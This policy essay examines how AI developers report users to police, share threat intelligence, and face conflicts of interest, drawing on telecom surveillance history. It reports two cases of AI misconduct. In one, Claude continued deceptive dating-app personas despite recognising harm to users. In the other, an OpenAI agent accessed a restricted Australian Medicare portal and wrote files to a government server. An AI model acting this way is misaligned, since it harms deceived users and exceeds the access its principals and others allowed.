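One motive for reporting is publicity. When Anthropic writes that Russian spies used Claude to run much of an operation, it also advertises how capable Claude is. Another motive is influence over regulation. After describing five cases of worrying biological research, Anthropic concluded that "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. That may be true, but a rule requiring such programmes would be much harder on rivals that let anyone download their models, because those rivals can't check who uses them.

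Anthropic's biology section is fairly restrained and includes details that a company trying only to frighten regulators would have left out. The company wrote that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude. It searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of which it described as ordinary civilian science. It also judged that Claude had given one bird flu researcher mainly clerical help.

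The report also contains admissions that make Anthropic look bad. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, sometimes after a user had mentioned a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. Readers have more reason to trust such admissions than claims that help sell the product.

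### When the suspect is a competitor

Anthropic's interests are most obvious in its reports on distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through thousands of fake accounts. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

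Anthropic is the victim and main witness in these distillation cases, and most of its evidence is in its own records. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and could gain customers if its findings persuaded the US government to restrict Chinese AI companies further. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation, but both compete with the same companies.

A company that accuses a competitor of stealing from it has an obvious interest, but the accusation may still be true, and governments should examine the company's evidence.

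As with Anthropic's espionage claims, an independent expert could check the records, including how the company linked the accounts to each rival and what its exchange counts mean. These counts depend on what Anthropic includes and don't measure how much a rival's model improved. Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to the Chinese company Zhipu, and counted 770,609 of them passing through a tool that cleaned up Claude's copied reasoning.

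Anthropic's investigation also uncovered secrets unrelated to copying. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, analysing footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Other requests exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. An intelligence agency would want this material whether or not Anthropic is right about distillation. But an agency that comes to value it may become less willing to question the company's commercial complaints.

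### Threats against the company's own staff

A developer has a similar conflict of interest when a user threatens its employees. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August 2026, based on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. On a Friday afternoon, a user told Claude he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. As of 4 September, police had not arrested him.

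In the model, L is much larger here because the company's own people could die. One would therefore expect a company to report a threat against its chief executive on weaker evidence than a threat against a stranger. This case doesn't show that Anthropic did so. The user had named a target and claimed to have a weapon, and the company waited from Friday to Tuesday, which doesn't suggest panic. The danger to AI companies' staff is also real. Days later, according to Brinsa, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed.

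Anthropic's employees should be as free as anyone else to call the police about a death threat. But the company has access to the user's private conversations and can choose which parts to pass on. When the threat is against an executive, it could ask a reviewer who doesn't work under that executive to decide whether to refer it. It could also count referrals about threats to its own staff separately, so that the public could see whether it protects strangers as readily.

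### Reasons to stay silent

The model so far leaves out the harm that reporting a real danger can do to the company. If police arrest a man who planned a murder with a chatbot's help, the news stories will name the chatbot. Customers may leave, either because the product helped him or because they have learned that staff can read their chats. The report also proves that the company knew about the danger, which lawyers can use against it if the police fail to stop him.

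If a correct report costs the company K, it reports when

p × (L − K) > (1 − p) × C

If K is larger than L, the company never reports, however sure it is. This can easily happen when a missed case is unlikely to come to light. If exposure would cost a company $10 million but has only a 1% chance of happening, L is $100,000, and a week of bad press could cost more than that.

Holding companies liable for what they know about users can lead them to report more or to report less. Once a reviewer has written "this user may kill someone", the company takes a serious legal risk by not reporting it, as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits show. This encourages the company to report the cases its staff have read, but also to have staff read fewer cases.

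These motives are weaker when a developer shares threat intelligence, because exposing a foreign hacking group lets it present itself as a defender. They are strongest when the company has to report its own mistake.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public healthcare got into a restricted part of an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that he called it "fundamentally unacceptable" and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

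The breach may have been minor. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had found evidence that the agent reached patients' records. OpenAI said the agent saw overall health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been affected.

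How much the delay counts against OpenAI depends on when the company noticed the access. If its staff knew in June, they waited 84 days to tell a government that might have had an intruder's files on its server. If they discovered the access only in a later review, the main failure was in how OpenAI monitored its agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays within the Australian government too, based on officials' emails and texts.

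Uncertainty about a user's intentions can't explain the delay, because this wasn't a referral and OpenAI didn't have to guess whether someone was joking or writing a novel. Once OpenAI had confirmed the access, p was close to 1, and under the original formula it would have reported at once. The version that includes K allows for silence, since the report was bound to embarrass OpenAI and Australia might never have noticed the breach otherwise.

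That same summer, OpenAI referred an average of more than two users a day to the police. Different teams presumably handled the two kinds of report, but the company was much quicker to tell the authorities about some of its users than about its own agent. A fixed deadline would help more with the company's own incidents than with referrals, because reporting an incident requires less time judging what someone else is thinking. California gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. The Medicare breach might not have been serious enough to qualify, but a similar Australian deadline, counted from the day of the access, would have been 3 July.

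## Whether reporting changes what users are willing to say

Referrals to the police could leave developers with less of the information that referrals depend on. Suppose a man is thinking about hurting his brother and considers telling a chatbot. If he does, the chatbot may persuade him to spend the night elsewhere or call a crisis line. If he believes the police could read the conversation, he may keep quiet, and then he gets no help and the developer has no warning to pass on.

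Researchers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech or searches because they think someone is watching. Most of the evidence is about government surveillance of the internet, and hardly any is about AI developers that report their users.

### Searches after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency, showing how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether people then avoided reading about terrorism. The study tracked views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about 19%. A statistical model that allowed for the existing trend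 put the immediate drop at over 30%.

Two wars in Gaza distorted these figures by sending huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the immediate drop was about 24%, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. With the article included, the long-term trend didn't change significantly, so the evidence is stronger for a sudden drop than for a lasting one.

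The Wikipedia figures can't show why people stopped reading. Penney compared the 48 articles with other groups of articles but had no true control group, because the surveillance could have affected everyone. Interest in terrorism may have been unusually high just before the disclosures because of the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which leans slightly towards reading anyway.

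In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had scored each term for sensitivity, so the researchers could compare risky searches with harmless ones. According to StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), Americans' searches for words that might interest their government fell slightly while searches overall kept growing. A general loss of interest in Google therefore can't explain the fall. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reported a 5% drop and said it didn't last.

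In a survey described by Strategic Study India (2016), 87% of American adults knew about the Snowden stories. About a third of those said they had changed their internet or phone habits, and 13% said they avoided certain terms online. Penney (2017) surveyed American internet users about how they would react to several hypothetical kinds of monitoring, and many expected to be more careful. But people are often poor at predicting their own behaviour, and those who say they will be careful may not follow through.

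These studies are an imperfect guide to the effect of referrals. The Snowden stories reached almost everyone, while many chatbot users may never have heard of referrals. A reader loses very little by skipping an encyclopedia article, but someone with nobody else to talk to loses a lot by closing the chat. Both differences suggest a weaker effect on chatbot users. But people reveal much more in a conversation than in a search, and a referral gives the police a person's name. The thought of a police visit might silence people who never worried about an intelligence agency.

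### What chatbot users accept and what they hide

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which their conversations went to an outside organisation. On average, users rated the appropriateness of the sharing at only 37.6 out of 100. Ratings did not detectably differ between hospitals and government agencies as recipients, or between advertising and fighting terrorism as purposes.

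Users rated sharing about four points lower on a 100-point scale when nobody had told them their data was collected than when they had been asked for consent. Telling them without asking made sharing about as acceptable as asking did. These results modestly support a rule published in advance, though the difference is small.

Users also preferred sharing without names or other personal details. Threat sharing can often leave these out, but a referral has to include them. But none of the scenarios involved an emergency, so someone who disliked all of them might still want a company to report a murder plan.

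Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) about how they weigh privacy against the benefits of a chatbot. Fifteen had removed or falsified personal details or asked only general questions, and five had avoided some tasks. One man who wanted financial advice didn't feel comfortable describing his income and children. He got less helpful answers and ended the conversation. A woman gave a false weight when she asked for a diet and exercise plan. If users also falsified details in conversations involving threats, a reviewer would have to judge the danger from false information.

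But eight of the 19 accepted the risk, and nine thought their data was already available elsewhere. The interviews took place in the summer of 2023, two years before OpenAI disclosed that it might refer users to the police, so they don't show how people respond to that possibility.

A friendly chatbot may overcome some of this caution. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. Privacy reminders can have the opposite effect. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a privacy panel inside a chatbot, and several participants said it made them more careful about what they typed. A warning beside the text box might therefore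 make far more people hold back than the same words in a privacy policy.

### Whether users know about referrals

No published survey appears to have asked people whether they know that AI developers refer users to the police. The closest is DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, which found that only 25% knew courts or police could subpoena AI chats. That question was about compelled disclosure, so awareness of referrals could be higher or lower. Among AI users, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend or a doctor. DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy and offers its own chatbot service, so it benefits from such findings.

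In a PasswordManager survey, 32% of respondents said it would be "devastating" if the government or police saw their chats. The share was similar for the AI company (30%) and their friends (34%).

People can dislike the idea of someone reading their chats and still want companies to report dangerous users. In a Canadian poll by the Angus Reid Institute (2026), 32% wanted to require AI companies to report "potentially illegal" activity, and another 45% wanted to require reports only of illegal activity. Among subscribers to The Logic, 77% supported mandatory reports of suspected imminent violence, though nearly all had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy.

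Public knowledge of referrals hasn't stopped people from using chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults used them in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although the question changed slightly. OpenAI had disclosed its referrals six months before the later survey. But these figures only count users, so they wouldn't show whether people had stopped mentioning suicidal or violent thoughts while continuing to use chatbots for other things.

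Nobody appears to have published survey or usage data on how people reacted to the arrest of the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported in September. Cheon and colleagues found that no major American company publishes the facts that decide a referral, so even users who followed the case can't know exactly what would get them reported. A cautious user may therefore avoid subjects that would never lead to a referral.

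### Moving to a model nobody watches

Wary users can also switch to an open model, such as Llama, that runs on their own computers. Some organisations already use open models to protect sensitive data, and Tran and colleagues give examples from medicine and journalism. If dangerous people do the same, developers can no longer see the warning signs they would have reported to the police, or collect the data on misuse that they rely on to share threat intelligence.

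In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, lowering the referral threshold raised the number of attackers referred from 72 to about 86. If the lower threshold also led more than about one in six attackers to keep quiet or leave, the company would refer fewer attackers than before, and it would probably still refer many more harmless people. Nobody knows whether the real share would be 1% or 50%.

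Most people probably won't switch to running their own models, because that takes some technical skill and a good computer, and the strongest models are usually available only as online services. An easier option is DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, which gives people anonymous access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer might still detect a murder plan sent through such a service but be unable to tell the police who wrote it. Anonymity would hinder threat sharing less than reports about individual users.

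### Criminals, troubled people and everyone else

Careful criminals have the most reason to leave, but they learn little from news of referrals, since developers already publicise their bans on hackers. Many hackers keep using these services anyway, presumably because the models are good. If a hacker switches to a weaker model, developers can no longer see the attacks, but the hacker has a worse tool. Developers then have less intelligence to share, but this isn't a chilling effect, because requests for ransomware don't need protection.

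Troubled people are the main concern, because they may need help and their messages may be the ones that contain a real warning. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that if they were hospitalized, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

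The participants also ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to a message about suicidal thoughts. Those most likely to need intervention had the weakest preference for it. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked crisis resources and contact with a human an average of 1.3 places above continued conversation. The gap was 0.54 places among those who had had such thoughts, and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk.

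This is only indirect evidence about referrals. The survey concerned suicide, not violence against others, and the chatbot offered to connect the user to a person, not to the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, but a frightened user may not know that. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a study of Reddit posts, quotes one person who described holding back in therapy because the therapist might "judge or even report what I say". If such a person came to fear the same from ChatGPT, they might not confide in anyone.

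Users wouldn't always be worse off if they lost these conversations. About three quarters of the participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues often found their chats helpful, but 54% had experienced at least one harmful response, such as a chatbot discouraging them from talking to other people. Someone who closes the chat may be better off if they call a friend instead, but probably isn't if they tell nobody.

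**Ordinary users** have no violent plans and would mostly lose convenience by holding back. A crime novelist might stop asking about poisons, and a student might avoid questions about terrorist groups. The Snowden studies are most relevant to these users, since nearly all the people who read about dirty bombs on Wikipedia are harmless. Each loses little, but there are hundreds of millions of them, and their silence doesn't make anyone safer.

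### Businesses and users abroad

Businesses have other people's secrets to protect. Five of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed were careful with work material because of company rules or confidentiality agreements, though the interviews weren't about the police. If a law firm in Munich asks Claude to summarise a client's account of a killing, and software flags it and an American reviewer reads it, the firm may have exposed its client's confidences even if the reviewer immediately sees that the user is a lawyer. The firm could reasonably choose a model that runs on its own servers instead.

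Threat sharing is less worrying to most businesses. A bank may be glad if a developer warns others about hackers who are attacking the bank, though it would still want the developer to leave out the bank's name and its customers' details.

Users outside the United States may also fear being reported to a foreign government. OpenAI's report on a Brazilian farmer, for example, went to the FBI first. A user who trusts the local police may not trust American agencies, especially when the conversation concerns politics or immigration. American cloud companies faced similar distrust after the Snowden disclosures in 2013.

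The evidence on foreign users is thin. Tran and colleagues found that it made no difference to users whether their chats went to an organisation in the United States, the European Union or China, but they asked only Americans. According to Priceonomics, Marthews and Tucker found that after the Snowden disclosures, people abroad also cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", while Americans didn't. This suggests that foreign users may withhold more kinds of information than Americans, including things no government is looking for.

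### An experiment on warnings about the police

Researchers could test the chilling effect directly by randomly showing people different notices before they talk to a chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment they could adapt. The 2,800 participants, all of whom had been in a personal dispute, were shown one of three banners or none, and each talked to a chatbot for eight turns.

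An experiment on referrals could recruit adults who have recently been in distress or very angry with someone, and divide them into four groups:

- The first group sees no notice.
- The second reads that staff may review worrying conversations.
- The third reads that the company tells the police only if a reviewer finds an imminent threat to another person's life.
- The fourth reads that the company may share conversations with the authorities at its discretion.

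Before the chat, each person would describe their problems in a confidential questionnaire. Researchers could then compare the answers with the chat to see what the person had left out, which usage data alone can't show. They couldn't promise complete secrecy, because they would have to help anyone in serious danger.

The groups would need to be large. If 30% of people mention a violent thought when they see no notice, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 23% with 700 people in each group, but they would need about 1,250 in each to detect a fall to 25%. They should also ask what people remember. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of people who had seen no label reported seeing one, and about a fifth of those who had seen a notice about the chatbot's intent failed to recall it correctly.

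Even a study of 5,000 people would include very few who were planning an attack. A developer could study a much larger group by showing the notices to randomly chosen users for several months. It could then compare how often users who saw the notices and those who didn't raised violence or suicide, and how many in each group left. It could count these with a system such as Anthropic's Clio, which uses AI to find patterns in conversations so that staff don't have to read them. A follow-up survey could ask those who left whether they had moved to another chatbot, talked to a person or told nobody.

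If the narrow notice silenced few people and the vague one silenced many, companies would have a strong reason to publish a narrow rule. If any mention of the police silenced the most troubled users, the case for keeping conversations away from the police would be much stronger. If none of the notices changed what users said, critics would have to rely on their other objections to referrals.

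## Whether suppliers stay independent: the record of telephone, email and cloud companies

A published rule on referrals protects users only if the company can keep to it when an agency asks for more than the rule allows. AI developers haven't been supplying governments with information long enough to show whether they can. Telephone, email and cloud companies have been doing so for much longer, and some found it hard to refuse requests.

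During the Second World War, the telegraph company Western Union gave American intelligence agencies copies of all international cables under an informal agreement called Operation Shamrock. According to *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, the company continued for another thirty years without any legal basis. It stopped in the 1970s, when a Senate investigation exposed the arrangement. After the attacks of September 2001, Western Union began cooperating informally again.

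### Telephone companies after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the US National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some communications without warrants. AT&T began handing over emails and phone calls within days, according to Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*, which draws on documents that Edward Snowden leaked. A second company did not start until February 2002. By 2011 AT&T was also delivering 1.1 billion records of domestic mobile calls a day under the Patriot Act.

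AT&T gave the NSA some material that no court had ordered it to provide. US wiretapping law doesn't cover emails between two foreigners abroad, even when they cross American cables. Intelligence officials said companies had supplied these emails voluntarily. In 2013 the NSA was processing 60 million such emails a day. In one document, the NSA told staff to be polite when they visited AT&T, because "This is a partnership, not a contractual relationship."

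The leaked documents refer to AT&T only by a code name. Journalists identified the company from details such as the repair date of a damaged undersea cable, and several former intelligence officials confirmed the finding. The identification is therefore strong, although AT&T declined to discuss it.

Qwest, a telephone company with 14 million local customers in the western United States, refused to take part. People familiar with the talks told reporters in 2006 that the NSA had wanted Qwest's call records without a court order. Qwest's lawyers asked the agency to take its proposal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that oversees such surveillance. The NSA declined because the court might not agree. It also told Qwest that no other big telephone company was refusing, and suggested that Qwest might lose future classified contracts if it did not cooperate. Qwest ended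 the talks in late 2004.

Joe Nacchio, who ran Qwest when the NSA first asked it for call records, later claimed that the government had punished the company for refusing by withholding contracts. He made that claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him, so it needs more support than his word. But several sources report the refusal. It shows that a large company could say no, though the NSA could still get some of the call records for Qwest's region from AT&T and Verizon, which also carried calls there.

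Customers filed dozens of lawsuits after the press exposed the warrantless programme in December 2005. In July 2008, Congress passed a law that gave the companies retroactive immunity. Liu (2008) explained in *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* that the attorney general could certify to a court that a company had helped with the programme between September 2001 and January 2007, and that officials had assured it in writing that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president. If "substantial evidence" supported the certificate, the judge had to dismiss the suit without anyone having to prove that the surveillance had been legal.

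Supporters of the immunity argued that companies would stop helping with intelligence work if they could be sued for it. That is a reasonable worry, because a company that receives an urgent request after an attack can't easily check a classified legal opinion. Opponents replied that Congress was removing the penalties meant to make companies refuse unlawful requests. Qwest's behaviour supports the opponents, since fear of heavy fines was one of its reasons for refusing. A company that expects Congress to grant it immunity has less reason to insist on a court order.

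### AT&T's Hemisphere programme

From 2007, a programme called Hemisphere let American police search AT&T's phone records quickly. US Senator Wyden (2023) wrote to the attorney general that the records went back to 1987 and grew by four billion a day. They also covered other companies' customers when their calls passed through AT&T's network, but didn't include what people said.

A 2019 report by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, which the department released in fuller form in 2025, explains why police liked Hemisphere. AT&T could answer requests within 48 hours, while other telephone companies took one to three months. Government grants paid for AT&T's analysts, who worked inside regional anti-drug offices. AT&T's managers asked the police whether they were satisfied with the analysts, as a business would ask its customers.

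Several features kept the programme out of sight:

- AT&T asked the government to keep it secret, according to The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program* (2025).
- Police needed only a subpoena in most states, and many agencies can issue one without a judge.
- Instructors told users not to put Hemisphere results in official files or court documents. Investigators could send an ordinary subpoena for the same records and show that to the court instead.
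- The money came through an obscure grant programme, so Hemisphere avoided a privacy review that direct funding from a federal agency would have required.

Officials also had doubts about Hemisphere. The FBI suspended its use of the programme in August 2010 and resumed in March 2011 with limits on what its agents could request. In 2013, a lawyer at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the programme's largest user, drafted a legal review in which she said she thought the subpoenas were valid but warned that the government couldn't escape the law by "working through private contractors". The DEA never finalised the review.

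The payments seem too small to explain AT&T's cooperation. Wyden lists White House grants totaling $6.19 million for nine of the years between 2009 and 2022, while AT&T's revenue was more than $100 billion a year. Some regional offices paid extra, but it is more plausible that AT&T wanted to stay on good terms with the government, a large customer and regulator. This is an inference, since AT&T has not explained its reasons.

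AT&T set conditions. A White House paper attached to Wyden's letter says the company rejected requests that lacked legal authority. For some of its advanced analysis, AT&T's lawyers also insisted on subpoenas showing that the company was legally compelled to do the work. That wording could protect AT&T from lawsuits, but it did little for the people whose records the police searched.

A separate DEA programme, which collected records of international calls from 1993 to 2013, shows how surveillance can avoid court review when the companies supplying the data don't object. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that officials saw little need for a careful legal review, partly because the DEA never intended to send a subpoena to an unwilling company. The DEA had justified the collection as a way to fight drug trafficking, but investigators also searched the records in other cases, including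 one about the American trade embargo on Iran.

Hemisphere continued for years under the name "Data Analytical Services" after the New York Times revealed it in 2013. In September 2024 the Biden administration told Wyden's office that it had stopped funding the programme.

Referrals from AI developers could be left out of court files in the same way. If OpenAI tips off the police and they then get a warrant for the user's chats, prosecutors could present the warrant without mentioning the tip. Court records in the Florida stalking case do describe OpenAI's report, but nobody outside the company and the police can check whether the other referrals were also disclosed.

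### Yahoo's two decisions

Yahoo fought one secret surveillance demand and later obeyed a broader one. In 2007 the US government ordered it to hand over customers' communications without a warrant for each account. Yahoo challenged the order in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, lost in April 2008, and appealed.

The government asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day until it complied, with the fine doubling every week. ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), written by Yahoo's lawyers, calculates that the fines would have totaled $26.25 million in the first four weeks and another $420 million in the next four. Yahoo's lawyers also had to argue without seeing much of the government's evidence or an earlier ruling on the procedures they were challenging.

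Yahoo lost the appeal in August 2008, but the judges rejected the government's argument that the company had no right to go to court on behalf of its users. If they had accepted it, nobody could have challenged such an order until prosecutors used the results against someone in a criminal trial.

The defeat also made it harder for other companies to resist. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that the government, with the court's permission, showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply. Customers did not know about this. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Oral Argument Transcript from the Protect America Act Litigation*, the court published an edited version of its opinion in January 2009 that did not name Yahoo, and the government released most of the filings only in September 2014.

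According to PBS, the law Yahoo had challenged was the predecessor of Section 702, which authorizes PRISM. Under PRISM, the NSA obtains the communications of chosen foreign targets from American internet companies. *Cooperation or Resistance?* found no evidence for early news reports that Google, Facebook and others had given the agency direct access to their servers. Companies are legally required to hand over communications under PRISM, whereas AT&T supplied foreign emails voluntarily. Customers did not know about either arrangement.

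In 2015 Yahoo received a classified order to search all its customers' incoming emails for a particular set of characters. Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016) relied on two former employees and a third person who knew of the events. They said Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, decided to comply partly because she and other executives expected to lose in court. Yahoo's email engineers wrote the search program without telling the security team, who found it within weeks and thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned and told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails.

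Yahoo called the story misleading and said no such scanning existed on its systems, which left open whether it had existed a year earlier. According to a news report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, Yahoo had apparently left the scanning out of its transparency report.

The 2008 defeat may have made Yahoo more willing to comply seven years later, though the sources don't establish that. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it received a secret order to add a search term to its classifiers. But because it already scans conversations, it couldn't argue, as Yahoo might have, that the search would require a new kind of program.

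### Companies that filter the state's requests

After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, American technology companies had a financial reason to resist government surveillance. Forecasts of their losses, mainly from foreign customers leaving, ranged from $35 billion to $180 billion. Many companies adopted stronger encryption and published transparency reports, and some went to court more often.

In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. The same year, an appeals court agreed with Microsoft that an American warrant didn't reach emails stored in Ireland. Congress changed the law in 2018 so that such warrants reach data abroad. Microsoft also sued over orders that stopped it from telling customers about searches, and dropped the case in 2017 after the Justice Department limited the use of those orders.

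Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) describes these companies as standing between the government and people's data. They can insist on proper legal procedure and challenge weak demands. They can also design products that make surveillance harder, as Apple did with encryption, or campaign for new laws. Their resistance brings secret surveillance to the attention of Congress and the courts. Rozenshtein also warns that a company that encrypts everything may prevent searches that elected legislators have allowed.

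Whether a company resists government demands depends heavily on its business. Apple had complied with similar unlocking orders at least 70 times before it chose to fight, and privacy helped it sell phones. Microsoft stored customers' data near where they lived, so it could easily follow the rule it was asking for in the Irish case, while Google and Facebook moved data around the world and would have struggled to follow it. Companies that resisted some demands still gave governments data in most cases. In the first half of 2017, Facebook, Google and Twitter each handed over at least some data in response to roughly 80% of American authorities' requests.

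An AI developer is a surveillance intermediary when the police bring it a warrant, but not when it refers a case to them. Cheon and colleagues point out that the police already suspect someone when they use a warrant, while in a referral the company finds the case itself. The police have therefore given no reasons for the company to test. No judge reviews the case before the referral, and transparency reports that count government requests will omit it.

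A developer can volunteer information to the police and still scrutinize their requests for it. OpenAI makes referrals, but it disclosed nothing in response to most of the emergency requests it received in late 2025. This suggests that it doesn't simply obey the police, though it hasn't explained its decisions, and some of the requests may have been badly written or concerned accounts it couldn't find.

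A company that starts a referral is in one respect more independent than one that answers a subpoena, because it chooses the case. But it risks losing that independence if an FBI agent then thanks a reviewer for the tip and asks her to look out for similar users, since by then the FBI has begun to direct the search.

### Google and Microsoft as voluntary suppliers

Google and Microsoft are the closest precedents for AI developers that share threat intelligence. Both have teams that track hackers across the company's email, cloud and security products. They publish technical reports, often with indicators of compromise, and warn customers targeted by government-backed hackers. Google also publishes regular bulletins on influence operations it has removed.

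These companies publish only part of what they know. Customers can buy more detailed intelligence. Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of flaws in its software, though in 2025 it restricted what some Chinese companies receive. Governments can also get more. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a free programme that offers threat intelligence to EU member states, Britain and several other European countries. In February 2022 its analysts detected new destructive malware in Ukraine hours before Russia's invasion and told the Ukrainian government directly.

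Ukraine shows the value of such a supplier. A company with customers in many countries may notice an attack before the victim's government does, and it can change its security products within hours.

Google and Microsoft also benefit because their reports advertise the security services they sell. Microsoft said in January 2023 that its security business had passed $20 billion in yearly revenue. Both companies sell cloud services to the Pentagon under a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion that they share with Amazon and Oracle. No public evidence shows that sharing threat intelligence won them that work, but officials' trust in their analysts presumably helps.

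Both companies can still refuse a government. Microsoft sued the Justice Department while selling software to most of the federal government. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. However, that refusal followed public exposure, and the unit was a much less important customer than the US government.

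Threat sharing rarely tests a company's independence, because an American company and the American government usually both want to stop Russian or North Korean hackers. It does when the hackers work for a friendly state. In early 2021 Google publicised and helped to fix eleven software flaws that a skilled group had been exploiting. This stopped the attack, but Google didn't publish who was behind it. Press reports then revealed that the group belonged to a Western government and was running a counterterrorism operation.

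In November 2022, Meta reported removing a network of fake accounts and linked it to people associated with the US military. This shows that a company can publicly implicate people tied to its own government, though Meta may have found this easier because outside researchers had already described the network.

### When a company's search counts as the government's

US constitutional law gives companies another reason to stay independent of the government. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so a company can usually search its own service without a warrant. If the government directs or encourages the search, the company may count as a government agent, and a judge may then exclude its findings from a trial.

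The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called the DEA. The agents looked inside the package themselves and tested the powder, which was cocaine. They didn't need a warrant, because the employees had acted on their own, the agents learned almost nothing new by looking inside, and the chemical test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

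Courts therefore ask whether the company acted for itself, and whether the police looked at more than the company had already seen.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four pictures attached to an email with a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, without anyone at AOL opening it. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email and all four pictures. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC counted as part of the government or as its agent, and that the analyst's search had gone further than AOL's. Ackerman's conviction still stood because the courts later found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

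In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of Wilson's attachments with images its employees had seen before. Nobody at Google opened the files, but a police officer did, without a warrant. A federal appeals court overturned the conviction because the officer had learned what the pictures showed, while Google had only a label for them. Other appeals courts have let police open matched files without a warrant, so whether police need one depends partly on where the case is heard.

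Both cases assume that people have a constitutional right to privacy in their email. Courts haven't settled whether the same is true of chatbot conversations. If it is, the rules would probably apply to referrals roughly like this:

| What happens | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A reviewer reads ten flagged messages and sends only those to the police | Police can read them without a warrant |
| Software flags ten messages and sends them before anyone reads them | Police need a warrant where courts follow *Wilson* |
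| A reviewer reads ten messages, but the company sends 2,000 | Police can read the ten but may need a warrant for the others |
| The FBI asks the company to search a user's chats informally | The search probably counts as the FBI's |
| A law requires the company to scan every chat for threats | A defendant can argue that every scan is a government search |

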